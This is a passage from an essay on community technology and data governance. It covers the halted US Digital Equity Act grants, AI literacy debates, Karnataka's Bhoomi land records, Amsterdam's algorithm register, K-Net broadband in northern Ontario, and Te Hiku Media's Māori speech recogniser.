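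A funder therefore needs both kinds of evidence, but even together they do not establish whether telecentres work, which would require a comparison over several years with similar places that had no telecentre. Surveys of this kind also count benefits to individuals, so they cannot show whether a village as a whole became better able to organise itself or bargain with outsiders, the benefit Stoecker cared about most.

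### The US Digital Equity Act

Later programmes put more of their money into people who can help, and less into shared machines. Practitioners now usually speak of digital inclusion, which means work to give everyone affordable connections, devices, skills and support. In November 2021, the United States Congress passed the Digital Equity Act and provided $2.75 billion for this work.

The Act was meant to help eight groups, including people on low incomes, older people, veterans, people with disabilities, rural residents and members of racial or ethnic minorities. About half of the money was for states, while cities and non-profits could compete for most of the rest. StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, lists the intended uses as digital skills training, preparation for work, devices and technical support.

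The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, chose the winners of the competition. NTIA's *Digital Equity Competitive Grant Program Applications Recommended for Award* (2025) includes $10.7 million for the organisation Ameelio to improve networks and provide tablets in prisons in Idaho and Utah. Another winner, the non-profit National Digital Inclusion Alliance, was to receive more than $25 million over five years. It planned to support 13 local partnerships with digital navigators (staff and volunteers who help people use online services) and expected to reach over 30,000 people.

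The money never came, because on 8 May 2025 President Trump announced an immediate end to the Act's programmes, calling it unconstitutional to allocate federal money by race. The alliance received a termination letter the next day. It sued in October, according to the American Library Association's *Federal court permits suit on Trump-halted Digital Equity Act to proceed* (2026).

On 15 July 2026, in *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Donald Trump et al* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with the government that the Act's provision on racial and ethnic minorities was unconstitutional. But he held that the rest of the Act could operate without it, so the alliance could continue its case. The government had already told him that it would restore the competition on those terms.

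The NTIA has been slow to revive its digital equity grant programme. It took the first formal step on 25 August, when it opened a 60-day public comment period on its application requirements, as Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported in *NTIA Begins Process to Revive Digital Equity Grant Program*. In late October the government told the judge that it was on track to open a new funding round in December, according to Neenan's *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (2026). The two sides have paused the lawsuit in the meantime.

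The alliance will have to apply again. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for job training, says it is unclear whether the government will honour any of the other earlier awards. It is also unclear what will happen to the states' share, which the lawsuit does not cover. California alone was expecting $70 million.

*Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*, a KFF Health News article, describes the delay's local effects. In north-western Ohio, Jamie Huber's organisation had been counting on a share of the alliance's grant. Its navigators teach at ten rural senior centres and help people who are unemployed or homeless look for work and housing online. Huber is now looking for other money to continue this work. In western Pennsylvania, a non-profit that has refurbished and given away more than 24,000 computers has cut staff and programmes.

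In this case, Congress had defined the problem and local organisations had proposed the solutions. The older people in Huber's classes in Ohio had no part in the funder's decision to cancel. Like the villagers who used SARI's NGO kiosks, they depended on a distant funder's willingness to continue the service.

### AI as a helper and as a subject to teach

Some local programmes have gone ahead without federal money and added AI to what they teach. In November, Newsroom America (2026) carried an announcement that Arlington County, Virginia, had awarded $500,000 to 12 organisations for digital navigation, devices, skills training and AI workshops. That averages about $42,000 each, which will not pay for much staff time.

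Programmes with so little money for staff may be tempted to have an AI system do the navigator's job. Kim and colleagues, whose interviews in Maryland found very high trust in AI, were studying this possibility, with an interest in chatbots and tutoring systems that find out what a person needs, answer questions and recommend next steps, as a librarian might. They recruited through a state-funded digital equity initiative, from people who had answered an earlier survey about getting help with technology. They did not reveal the subject of the interviews when they asked for volunteers, to avoid attracting only people with a special interest in AI.

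This was a sensible precaution, but the group was still not typical. All 22 interviewees had jobs and only two lived in rural areas. They usually spent three or four hours a day online and had technical trouble several times a year. People like this may well manage with a chatbot, but someone about to lose their home may need a person they trust. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust in the navigator was essential when people wanted help with housing, work or health care.

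Kim and colleagues report that the interviewees also wanted institutions to stay involved and to make AI support fairer and easier to get. The study gives a library some reason to offer a chatbot outside opening hours, but no good reason to dismiss its desk staff.

The other question is what people should learn about AI. Chew, Soon and Kaur (2026), in *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore*, argue that cheap tools have spread access to AI quickly but not its benefits evenly, and that some people are more exposed to its risks than others. Gurstein made much the same point about the internet. Most people who design AI courses would now say that access is not enough, but they disagree about how far the teaching should go.

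Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, think AI literacy should include taking part in governance. They looked at four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four teach people to operate AI tools, check the results and behave responsibly. Lund and Teel accept that these skills are useful, but object that such courses produce careful consumers who never ask who built a system, what went into its training data or how they might get it changed.

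Lund and Teel propose that people learn to use AI for their own purposes, question the assumptions behind its answers and influence the rules. To practise questioning assumptions, learners could ask a chatbot for the dominant view on a controversy, then for a dissenting view, and then whose perspectives its training data leave out. Learning to influence the rules could involve anything from answering a public consultation to organising a trade union. Like Stoecker, Lund and Teel draw on Freire, and they want learners to be able to change their situation as well as adapt to it.

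Part of Lund and Teel's case is weak. They attribute the gap in the frameworks to the interests of the institutions that write them, which they say are typically the ones that create AI systems, but none of their four examples comes from a company that sells AI. They also concede that the frameworks differ a good deal. UNESCO calls students "co-creators", and Penn State's framework deals explicitly with equity, labour and democracy. Still, they argue that none of the four treats participation in governance in any substantial way.

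A practical argument also supports the narrower frameworks. A navigator may have one hour with someone who needs to apply for a job that afternoon, and a lesson on who controls AI would be a poor use of that time. Learning how to influence a decision is also frustrating if nobody with authority will listen. Lund and Teel have not tested their proposal on a class and describe it as a theoretical frame that still has to be turned into teaching.

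The Maryland interviews still support much of what they say, because more practice with the tools would probably not have made the interviewees notice the risks. A beginner's course can reasonably leave governance out, but residents who have to judge an AI system need to study that system and know which decisions are still open.

### Paying for staff, training and upkeep

The sources mostly agree on what keeps this kind of public service going. Help from staff matters most where users have the least experience. In Bangladesh, nearly half of the users whom Sey and colleagues surveyed asked for help on every visit or most visits. Libraries and telecentres were about six times as likely as internet cafés to offer training on the premises. In Tamil Nadu, training for kiosk operators and a good relationship with the company that supported the kiosk were each associated with the kiosk staying open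 longer.

Telecentres still need funding after they launch. Sey and colleagues advise venues not to rule out fees, but warn that a fee may exclude the people a programme is for. SARI's private kiosks show how hard it is to cover costs with fees alone. Gurstein included funding and regulation in his seven elements of effective use and wanted both settled from the beginning, and nothing in this evidence suggests he was wrong.

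Residents who oversaw an AI system would have many of the same needs. Suppose a city asks 12 people to oversee software that ranks applications for housing. Somebody has to explain the software to them, collect complaints from applicants and chase the housing department for answers. Volunteers with jobs and children will not keep up this regular work for long. The 12 will need training at the start and again whenever the supplier changes the software or members leave. They will also depend on the supplier, much as kiosk owners depended on n-Logue. If the supplier will not hand over records or answer questions, they can do very little.

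Oversight groups could save money on equipment, because a few computers and a room in the library would probably be enough. But they would need public or charitable money, because they would have nothing to sell. A kiosk owner can charge for a printout or an hour online, but no applicant is going to buy an hour of oversight. Oversight also helps everyone in the queue for housing, including people who have never heard of the group. The survey in Chile is mildly encouraging, since people there were willing to pay for libraries they did not use themselves.

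The city is the obvious funder, but it also owns the system that the group is supposed to criticise. If the city can stop the money at any time, members may hold back criticism in their report. A grant for several years would help, especially if the city paid it in advance to an organisation that the residents controlled. A promise of several years' funding offers much less security. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance was promised more than $25 million over five years and received nothing.

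## Land records in Karnataka and an AI planning tool for Indian villages

The kiosks around Melur lost their government services after about a year. In the neighbouring state of Karnataka, the government ran the kiosks itself and built the service around a single document, the land record that farmers need for a bank loan. The programme, Bhoomi ("land"), has lasted more than 20 years.

### How farmers got a land record

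The document is the Record of Rights, Tenancy and Crops (RTC), and each plot has one. *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025), a draft study of Karnataka's system, lists the RTC's 13 columns. They cover the plot's number, area, soil and irrigation, its owners and their shares, changes of ownership, loans and court cases, and who grows what on it. An RTC supports a claim to land but is not a title deed.

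Before Bhoomi, about 9,000 village accountants kept these records by hand, each for three or four villages. A farmer had to track down the accountant, who was often travelling, and then wait 3 to 30 days for a copy. Rajeev Chawla, who wrote the account *Bhoomi* while he was the state's secretary for e-governance, puts the usual bribe at 100 to 2,000 rupees (about $2 to $43 at the time). A deliberately ambiguous entry might cost 10,000 rupees. The public could not inspect the registers, and updating a record after a sale or inheritance could take a year or two.

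India's central government had funded pilots to computerize land records in Karnataka since 1991, but had not paid for computers in the sub-district offices where officials updated the records. The state then ordered every sub-district to finish computerizing its records by March 2002 and paid the costs the central government had not covered. Staff entered about 20 million records belonging to 6.7 million farmers. At kiosks in 177 sub-district offices, anyone could give an owner's name or a plot number, pay 15 rupees and get a signed printout within half an hour. Officials had to process changes of ownership in order of arrival, and a farmer who had waited more than 50 days could go to another officer.

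The government promised farmers easy access to records that nobody could tamper with, and expected fewer land disputes. From the start, it also planned to let banks, courts and private companies use the database.

Officials defined the problem and discussed the software at their own workshops. Farmers became involved late in the process, when the revenue department issued free printouts in 2001 for them to check. Women in one village told a journalist that they had never seen theirs. Farmers also could not refuse the new system, because once officials had certified a sub-district's database, they declared that only the computerised RTC was valid.

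### Faster service and fewer bribes

The best-known evaluation is a survey from July 2002 by the Public Affairs Centre, an independent organisation in Bangalore. Chawla reports its results.

| What users reported | Old system | Bhoomi |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a bribe | About two-thirds | 3% |
| Got the record in one visit | 5% | 72% |
| Waited ten minutes or less | 27% | 79% |
| Received a document without errors | 63% | 74% |
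| Asked for an error to be corrected | 49% | 93% |
| Got a timely response to that request | 4% | 58% |

The state government had asked for the survey. In DQWeek's *'Bhoomi' project earns top marks*, the centre's founder said officials wanted an independent assessment to lend the findings credibility. Chawla's summary gives no sample size. Still, the differences in bribes and visits are probably too large to result only from choosing sympathetic respondents.

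The survey covered people collecting copies, so it is much weaker evidence about changes of ownership. Chawla concedes that officers still had a great deal of discretion over these changes. He estimates that farmers saved more than 800 million rupees a year, mostly in bribes. This implies about six million copies a year, three times the number he uses to calculate the state's cost per copy.

In January 2001, two researchers interviewed 23 users at one early kiosk, and 20 of them preferred the old system of going to the accountant, mainly because power cuts stopped the kiosk for hours at a time. Chawla says the project later overcame many such problems. But a farmer in the north of the state complained that the bus cost 10 rupees on top of the 15 for the record, and that queues could make the trip last two days.

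The faster service has lasted. The recent evaluation found that anyone can now download an RTC for 25 rupees, and that officials usually record a sale within 10 to 18 days. The accuracy of the records is a bigger problem. When Bhoomi won a United Nations award, an Indian cabinet minister called it "garbage in, garbage out" because the state had not cleaned up the records before digitising them. Chawla replied that they "all knew it was garbage," according to India TV.

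For the same evaluation, researchers checked 50 plots in each of two villages and found errors, most of them minor, in a quarter of the records. They chose the villages with the revenue department's help and found plots through personal contacts, so the error rate is not an estimate for the whole state. Across the state, local officials have reported that about 4.8 million of the listed owners are dead. Owners cannot apply online to correct a mistake and have to visit a government office. In *Techno-politics of Information and Communication Technologies (ICTs)*, an ethnography of government offices in southern India, Hasan (2021) argues that digitisation shifts the work of repairing records onto individuals.

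### Landlords and developers

A farmer benefits from getting a cheap copy of a land record, but other people can use the same service for different ends. *Enactment of Technology Structures in ICT4D Projects* (Prakash and De, 2007) compares two districts with different histories of landholding, using about 160 interviews with farmers, labourers, moneylenders, bank staff and officials.

Most farmers in Mandya had long owned their land and used RTCs mainly to borrow from banks. In Koppal, many farmers were tenants without papers. The law had abolished tenancy, and a tenant whose name appeared in the cultivator column would have a stronger claim to the land. Landlords therefore collected fresh copies of their RTCs at least once a year to check that no tenant's name had appeared. One schoolteacher who let out his land did not care about mistakes elsewhere in his record as long as he was listed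 as the cultivator.

Before Bhoomi, the landlords had kept tenants out of the records with help from village officials, and the kiosks made the records easier to check. Prakash and De do not measure how many tenants lost a claim as a result, but their comparison is good evidence that the same service can help small farmers in one district and landlords in another.

*The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*, by Bhuvaneswari Raman, reports that property developers were the dominant users of the records in the land administration of Bangalore, the state capital. The paper draws on fieldwork that Raman, Solomon Benjamin and colleagues did just outside the city between 2003 and 2005, and on later interviews. With a plot number, a developer could look up the status of the owner's claim and find plots in dispute. Developers combined this information with money, knowledge of family crises and physical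 force to make owners sell.

Raman also argues that once courts accepted only the digital RTC as proof, poorer people could lose disputes they might previously have won. They often held land through other papers, such as an agreement on stamped paper that village elders had witnessed. LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013), which summarises an article by Raman and Benjamin, adds that the state reduced more than 1,500 types of landholding to 256. Raman and Benjamin think both changes hurt very small farmers.

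Some of these claims are stronger than others. Chawla confirms that officials made the computerised RTC the only valid version, although Raman goes further, saying that courts disregarded other kinds of paper too. Her account of how developers used the records is plausible and rests on interviews and observation. The weakest claim is that Bhoomi caused poor people to lose land. Raman does not count lost plots or make any comparison with places that kept paper records, and competition for land around Bangalore was growing anyway. The fieldwork also provides little evidence about remote villages where no developer wants to build.

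None of this contradicts the 2002 survey, which asked people how they got a record and not what others did with it.

### Effective data use

Gurstein (2010), in *Open Data*, drew the general lesson from Benjamin's work that open data can end up "empowering the empowered". Everyone around Bangalore could get the land records on the same terms, but wealthier people could also pay surveyors and lawyers to find gaps in a title and challenge it in court. Gurstein compared this to the equal right of a pauper and a millionaire to buy a printing press. His claim that digitisation had the "direct effect" of shifting wealth and power goes further than the evidence can support.

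He was still in favour of open data. He wanted governments to combine it with effective data use, an extension of his earlier idea of effective use, so that as many people as possible could turn the data into something useful to them. In the passage that Clift (2010) circulated to an open-government mailing list, Gurstein named several things to consider:

- whether people can get and afford internet access
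- the language of the data
- the technical or professional skill it takes to interpret them
- training in using and visualising data

This list includes less than the people in his own example needed. A small landowner who could read every record in the database would still lose to a developer with better lawyers, and a tenant in Koppal needed someone to enforce the tenancy law. Training would help them understand what was happening, but they would also need legal help to stop it.

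One objection, made in a reply on downes.ca, is that closed paper records favour the rich even more. The bribery figures support this, but a government can also give farmers cheap copies of their own records without letting developers browse everyone else's. Karnataka has since put a similar limit on property deeds. Anyone who logged in could once read a whole deed, but after some cases of identity theft the state began to show only the first page or two and charge for the rest. A fee will not deter a developer, however, and no restriction of this kind would have helped the tenants in Koppal, because their landlords were looking up their own land.

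### A public register of algorithms

Some governments now publish descriptions of the algorithms they use, partly so that the public can hold them to account. On the Dutch national register, the Municipality of Amsterdam lists more than 50 algorithms, including ones for parking enforcement and a model that predicts lead pipes. Each entry gives a short description, category, status and list of any impact assessments, and links to more detail. Most entries date from September 2025.

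Anyone with an internet connection can open the register, but welfare applicants would have to know that it exists, suspect that an algorithm had handled their application, and work out which entry described that algorithm.

Reading it is harder, at least in English. The entry for Smart Check, the welfare algorithm that a residents' council opposed, says the tool decides whether "a life support application is research-worthy", meaning whether staff should investigate someone's welfare application. A map of crowding in the city is listed as "Print image". Most assessments appear as abbreviations, such as DPIA for a data protection impact assessment, and many entries list none. One of these entries is for a face-comparison system that the city uses to register people and classifies as "impactful". The blank field could mean that nobody assessed the system or that nobody filled in the form.

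Acting on an entry is harder still. The list gives Smart Check's status as "out of use", but does not include why the city stopped using it or how a resident might get another system stopped. Journalists, researchers and lawyers can do a lot with such a list, but a welfare applicant probably cannot do much without their help.

Gurstein's worry therefore applies less strongly to the register, which discloses the city's affairs, than to land records, which disclose poor people's affairs to anyone who wants their land. The more likely failure is that the people affected never use the register. Amsterdam could apply his conditions by including a plain-language explanation of the algorithm and a link to its entry in every letter about a decision the algorithm influenced. It could also pay an independent adviser to help people object.

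### Planning wells and ponds with Commons Connect

Commons Connect, an AI tool for planning wells, ponds and small dams in Indian villages, involves residents earlier. They add to the data and can dispute them before anyone decides what to build. A non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi developed the tool and has tested it with local civil society organisations.

The non-profit's data scientists first use machine learning on satellite and environmental data to map a village's water bodies and track changes in its rainfall, crops and tree cover. This analysis cannot show who is allowed to draw water from a well, so the tool also depends on landscape stewards, usually young people from the area, whom the civil society organisations train. The stewards visit each settlement and ask residents who owns and uses each well and whether it needs repair. They also record households'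 caste, income and livelihoods.

Residents and stewards then discuss the combined map and agree on proposals, which the tool turns into a project report. The report goes to the village council and then to the panchayat, the local government for a group of villages, which decides what to approve. At the time of the study, most of the money for such works came from India's rural employment guarantee scheme.

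Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino studied nine pilot locations for the University of Manchester in April and November 2025 (*Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, 2026). They spoke to 58 people: 25 community members, 18 stewards, and 15 staff of the non-profit and its partners.

The staff said they began with a problem rather than an app. Money from the employment scheme was reaching some villages and not others, and powerful families dominated the meetings where people asked for it. Members of lower castes often lived up to a few kilometres from the centre and did not attend. More of them took part when discussions were held in each settlement. The maps also gave them something specific to argue about. One steward described a comparison showing two wells for the most disadvantaged groups and ten for other castes.

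Nobody had to accept the tool's output. One steward estimated the gap between the map and conditions on the ground at 10 to 20 per cent, adding that in such cases "we take the suggestion of the villager". A staff member at a partner organisation said that a technical reason was not enough to reject a request. Villagers could therefore overrule the AI but not the panchayat, so their proposals were still a form of consultation.

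Ganapathy and colleagues also found that villagers and stewards depended heavily on outsiders. The app worked in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada and English, but the project report, which officials would read, came only in English. Stewards needed help to interpret the graphs, and most other villagers seemed unlikely to manage the tool on their own. Residents risked supplying data that they had little power to use.

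The study has serious limits, most of which Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge. The non-profit introduced the researcher to its partners, who organised the visits and whose staff translated in one district. Most of what the study reports about the poorest villagers comes from staff and stewards. The study does not show that any disadvantaged group received more wells or ponds, and it does not compare the villages with others that held the same meetings using paper maps. Such meetings were common in Indian villages long before AI, and Ganapathy and colleagues suspect that the meetings and the training mattered more than the software.

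The study also doesn't settle who owns the data and who may use them, although it describes them as open to all the groups involved. Ganapathy and colleagues say the question will need more attention as the tool spreads. Given what happened with Bhoomi, it would be sensible to settle it before the tool spreads, because a record of which households depend on a shared well would be very useful to someone trying to buy the land around it.

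## A First Nations broadband network and a Māori speech recogniser

Two Indigenous organisations addressed ownership early. In northern Ontario, a tribal council has run a computer network since 1994, and the communities it serves own the local parts. In Aotearoa New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected recordings of the Māori language, trained software to transcribe speech, and kept control of the recordings and the software.

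### From a bulletin board to broadband

First Nations are Indigenous communities in Canada, each with an elected chief and council. In 1992, six of them in north-western Ontario formed a tribal council called Keewaytinook Okimakanak, Oji-Cree for "Northern Chiefs", to share specialist staff. Their chiefs sit on its board, and it advises the six governments without taking over their powers. Most places in the region have no year-round road. A one-way flight to the nearest town cost C$400 to C$1,000 in the mid-2000s.

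The villages had no high schools, so students as young as 14 boarded in distant towns for eight months of the year. Many were lonely, and many dropped out. *The K-Net Development Process* (Fiser, Clement and Walmark, 2006) reports that the council's education staff talked to families, school authorities and neighbouring councils about this before anyone had thought of a computer system. In 1994 they came up with a bulletin board on which students could exchange text messages with people at home. A regional Aboriginal board contributed C$80,000.

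This bulletin board was the start of K-Net, short for Kuh-ke-nah, which means "everyone". Schools paid about C$25 an hour in peak-time phone charges to use it. Staff flew floppy disks to and from the schools that could not connect. Budka, Bell and Fiser report in *MyKnet.org* that by 1996 the bulletin board had 730 users in 21 First Nations.

Satellite links for schools came next, followed by broadband in 2001. As late as 1999, Keewaywin and North Spirit Lake each had a single payphone for about 150 people. *The K-Net Story* (Beaton, 2004), written by a member of K-Net's staff, reports one phone for 400 people in two of the communities. By 2005, 40 First Nations had broadband in most homes.

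K-Net does not deserve all the credit for this. In 1999 the national telecoms regulator ordered phone companies to provide basic service in remote areas, and Bell Canada spent about C$15 million on new infrastructure there, so some improvement would have come anyway. But according to *The Kuhkenah Network (K-Net)* (Carpenter, 2010), K-Net had taken part in the hearings and influenced the ruling. It also went straight to broadband, when the ruling required only a phone line and dial-up internet. Carpenter was K-Net's business manager, and most of the other evidence also comes from people close to the network, including Walmark, who worked for the tribal council's research institute.

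### Who decided, owned and paid

K-Net looked for "community champions", residents with a cause and plenty of local contacts, who might be nurses or councillors. Before a project or upgrade, the community had to explain, largely through its champions, why the technology would meet a social need. Residents discussed the plans at town hall meetings and on call-in shows on community radio. The result could be a better way of organising staff, with no new technology. K-Net was working this way before Stoecker recommended something similar. A First Nation could also stay out, although that must have been unattractive to a village with one payphone.

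Ownership was divided, as this summary of Fiser and colleagues' account of 2005 shows.

| Part of the network | Who owned or ran it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and wireless links inside a community | The First Nation, usually through its government office | Mostly outside grants for construction, then fees from homes, offices and the clinic |
| Long-distance lines | Bell Canada, which rented them to K-Net | Bell and public funders for construction, then C$2,075 a month per community in rent |
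| Satellite capacity | Telesat, which had donated its use to the federal government for public benefit | Telesat's gift, worth about C$8 million over 15 years, and federal money for ground stations |
| Shared servers, help desk and training | The tribal council | Part of each community's monthly fee, and project grants |

Each First Nation acted as its own internet provider and set its own prices, such as C$25 a month for internet alone or C$60 with cable television. It also had to support the training and employment of local technicians. Trained technicians often moved away, and their successors got help from technicians elsewhere on the bulletin board.

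A community on the land lines owed K-Net about C$2,675 a month. If it had a telehealth service, the federal health department covered more than half of this by paying C$1,600 a month for the clinic's connection and support. The private kiosks in Tamil Nadu had no customer like that and relied on small fees from villagers.

The communities connected by satellite also had to share capacity. Dividing it equally would have left each of them with too little for a medical video call, so K-Net pooled it. When one village was using video to see a patient, e-mail slowed down in the others. A commercial provider might have sold the capacity to whoever paid most.

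Outside funders paid for most of K-Net's construction and more than half of its running costs. FedNor, a federal agency, contributed about C$14 million between 1999 and 2005. Fiser and colleagues ask who really owns a network funded this way. The First Nations controlled the local lines and prices, but the programmes delivered over the network had to suit the funders. Evaluations of telehealth focused on savings for the health department. Because K-Net's internet high school let students live at home, the federal government reduced the school's funding by the amount it would have spent on their travel and board.

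### What the network delivered

Telehealth began in 2002 in the six founding communities and had reached 25 by 2005. A nurse at the local clinic holds a camera to a rash or a stethoscope to a chest, and a doctor at a distant hospital looks or listens. The network handled more than 1,500 sessions in its first three years. In one case, a man in Fort Severn, Ontario's most northerly community, badly broke a bone. The clinic sent doctors a digital X-ray, which allowed them to refer him to a specialist in Winnipeg before the air ambulance arrived. This saved four hours of flying, worth about C$4,000.

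Telehealth replaces only some travel. Carpenter cites a pilot which found that a quarter of medical consultations could take place remotely. But the service has lasted, and Keewaytinook Okimakanak supports video consultations in 27 remote First Nations. Its sites there and simpler web-based sites elsewhere in Ontario together handled more than 3,800 clinical encounters in the year to March 2022. An emergency video service gave urgent help to 97 people in the same year. These figures measure use, not whether people became healthier.

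Keewaytinook Internet High School's early results were weak. It opened with two grades. Students worked in a local classroom with an adult present, while their teachers were spread across the network. In 2003–04 its 141 students earned 269 credits, fewer than two each. An Ontario diploma required 18 compulsory credits plus optional ones. Fiser and colleagues point out that many pupils in the region were two grades behind before they reached high school.

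The school now teaches up to university preparation and had 64 graduates in 2025–26, according to Keewaytinook Internet High School's *2026-2027 School Year*. The local news site YourKenora's *Indigenous school board marks record year for online high school graduates* reports 63, including 18 adults, and says this is more than double the year before. Without enrolment figures, we can't tell what share of students finish, but about 60 graduates in a year is a real gain in a region where people used to leave home at 14 to study.

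MyKnet.org was K-Net's most popular service for a while, but it is the one that failed. K-Net launched it around 2000 to give First Nations people free homepages without advertising. At its height it had more than 30,000 accounts and about 25,000 active homepages, in a region with an Indigenous population of about 45,000. People announced births and deaths on it, followed their relatives' movements and organised relief after a fire. Some adults watched young people's pages for signs of depression and stepped in. Budka and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 1,006 users in which almost 78 per cent used it to keep in touch with family and friends.

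Commercial social networks then drew people away. In 2014 K-Net moved the service to cheaper software, and everybody who wanted to stay had to build a new page. Budka (2021) recounts in *The rise & fall of an indigenous web-based platform* that only 2,900 homepages were left in early 2019, and that K-Net closed the site a few months later. A community that owns a social network can't stop its members from joining a bigger one where more of their friends are. Losing users to commercial networks matters less for the cables, since people can use Facebook over a community-owned connection.

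### K-Net in 2026

K-Net has grown to serve more than 100 sites belonging to First Nations and their organisations. Each First Nation still owns its local network. An upgrade in 18 communities has given homes in its coverage area download speeds of at least 50 megabits per second, and K-Net will maintain the service for at least five years. K-Net's *Broadband Upgrade Project Complete in 18 First Nations* describes the communities' services as often more affordable than Starlink, the commercial satellite service, but gives no prices.

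The network still depends on grants. Proposal Forge's page *Keewaytinook Okimakanak*, compiled from federal grant records, lists 26 grants from one department to the tribal council, totalling C$106.3 million. One grant of C$9.6 million was for 3,060 households in 18 communities, or about C$3,100 per household. Another of C$35 million was for fibre to 182 households in Fort Severn and Peawanuck, or about C$192,000 per household. No company would spend that much to gain 182 customers, and the residents could not pay it themselves.

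Fort Severn and Peawanuck are still waiting for the fibre. In December 2025 the regulator raised the subsidy for their satellite service to C$10.6 million and extended it to four other communities whose fibre was also late (CRTC, 2025). The subsidy ends in June 2027 for those four and in March 2028 for Fort Severn and Peawanuck. In June 2026 the regulator let the council claim the money as often as monthly instead of quarterly, because the council is a non-profit that runs several projects with different payment dates (CRTC, 2026). The council can therefore be short of cash even when the money has been approved.

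The mobile service has a similar problem. K-Net runs 25 cellular sites on old 3G equipment and had spent over two years looking for money to replace it, according to its *KNET Statement on the Upcoming Rogers 3G Shutdown* (2025). The national carrier Rogers planned to switch off its own 3G network at the end of 2025, which threatened to cut off K-Net's customers when they travelled. K-Net (2025) announced that November that Rogers had agreed to let them roam on its older 2G network. Visitors who used another regional carrier would lose service in the First Nations until somebody paid for new equipment.

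Phone companies had also needed public money and a regulator's order before they served these places properly, so none of this means that community ownership failed. But a First Nation that owns its cables still has to apply to the federal government for funding when they wear out.

### OCAP and CARE

Carpenter begins the account of K-Net with the OCAP principles, which First Nations leaders drew up in 1998 while they were planning their own national health survey. They had seen governments and universities study their people for decades, often without permission or any report back. The First Nations Information Governance Centre now looks after the principles, which have four parts:

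- **Ownership**: a First Nation owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
- **Control**: it can direct research and data management that affect it, from the planning to the final use.
- **Access**: it can get at data about itself wherever they are, and decide who else may.
- **Possession**: it physically holds the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce.

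OCAP applies the idea of data sovereignty to First Nations. In 2019 an international network, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, published the CARE principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere. Scientists had been promoting data that anyone could find and reuse, and the alliance thought this ignored differences in power. *Collective benefit* means that the people concerned should gain from use of the data. *Authority to control* recognises their right to govern it. *Responsibility* obliges those who work with the data to build good relationships and local skills, and to explain how the work supports the people. *Ethics* requires them to weigh harms and benefits, including those of future uses, from the people's point of view.

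OCAP is more concrete, because anyone can check which server holds a database. CARE places more obligations on outsiders who already have the data and may never return it. Neither is itself a law, so both depend on contracts, research rules or the goodwill of whoever holds the data.

Both differ from individual consent, in which each person decides about their own information. A dispute between the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona State University shows why individual consent can be inadequate. In the early 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for research that they understood to be about diabetes. The consent form was much broader, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations. The findings concerned the whole tribe, including people who had never given blood, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its own origins.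 The university paid $700,000 and returned the samples in a 2010 settlement. Under OCAP, the tribe as well as the donors would have had to approve each new use.

The collective decision is made in addition to the individual one, so a chief's approval should not oblige anyone to give blood. The question is harder when a person wants to share something and the community has said no. The principles tend to favour the community, a position that is easier to defend for genetic data or sacred knowledge than for someone's own holiday photographs.

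### How Te Hiku built a recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in New Zealand's far north that belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes. It began as a radio station and has decades of recordings, many of them of elders who grew up speaking Māori. Learners cannot search the audio without transcripts, and too few people were fluent enough to write them all. The AI project began because Te Hiku itself wanted software to write the first drafts.

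Te Hiku needed labelled speech, which is recordings paired with the exact words spoken. In 2018 it ran a competition in which groups read sentences aloud from a website. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours of speech. Labelling took little work because the text had been written before it was read aloud.

To learn from such pairs, a recogniser first cuts each recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. A neural network then estimates how likely each letter is in each slice. Nobody has marked where one letter ends and the next begins, so the training method adds up the probabilities of all the ways the slices could spell the correct sentence. It adjusts the network to increase that total and repeats this many times over the whole collection. A separate model of written Māori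 can then help choose between spellings that sound alike.

Māori suits this method fairly well because its spelling is regular. Vowel length matters, however: *keke* is a cake and *kēkē* is an armpit.

The usual measure of the result is the word error rate, taken on recordings that the network has not heard:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

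Te Hiku adapted an open-source recogniser from the Mozilla Foundation and reported 86 per cent accuracy for its first version. By 2024 it was using software and chips from Nvidia and reporting 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. If those figures count words, 92 per cent still means about one error in every 12. That is accurate enough to save a transcriber a lot of typing, but the transcripts would need checking before publication. The figures may also come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to how much the recogniser improved. The archive is full of elders talking over each other, which is harder to recognise than someone reading a sentence from a screen.

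### The licence and the refusal

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings and does not claim to own them outright. Its Kaitiakitanga License is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants the data or tools must ask, and Te Hiku agrees only if the use respects Māori values, stays within what the contributors consented to, and returns the benefits to Māori. Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress.

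Most open-source licences let anyone use the material for any purpose. Te Hiku itself relied on open-source software, but argued that most Māori lacked the money and training to profit from open data, while large companies could do so immediately. Gurstein had the same worry about the land records around Bangalore, but Te Hiku acted on it before releasing anything.

Te Hiku also refused to sell recordings of Māori speech to Lionbridge, an American company that supplied language data to technology firms. Lionbridge offered $45 an hour, or about $14,000 for Te Hiku's 310 hours. Te Hiku feared that outside companies would use the recordings to sell Māori people services in their own language, which children had been punished for speaking in schools run by earlier governments.

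Te Hiku was able to refuse partly because it had public money. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded it NZ$13 million over seven years to develop language technology, and that period is now nearly over. Its position is a little like K-Net's, in that it controls the data and the models while a government has paid for much of the work.

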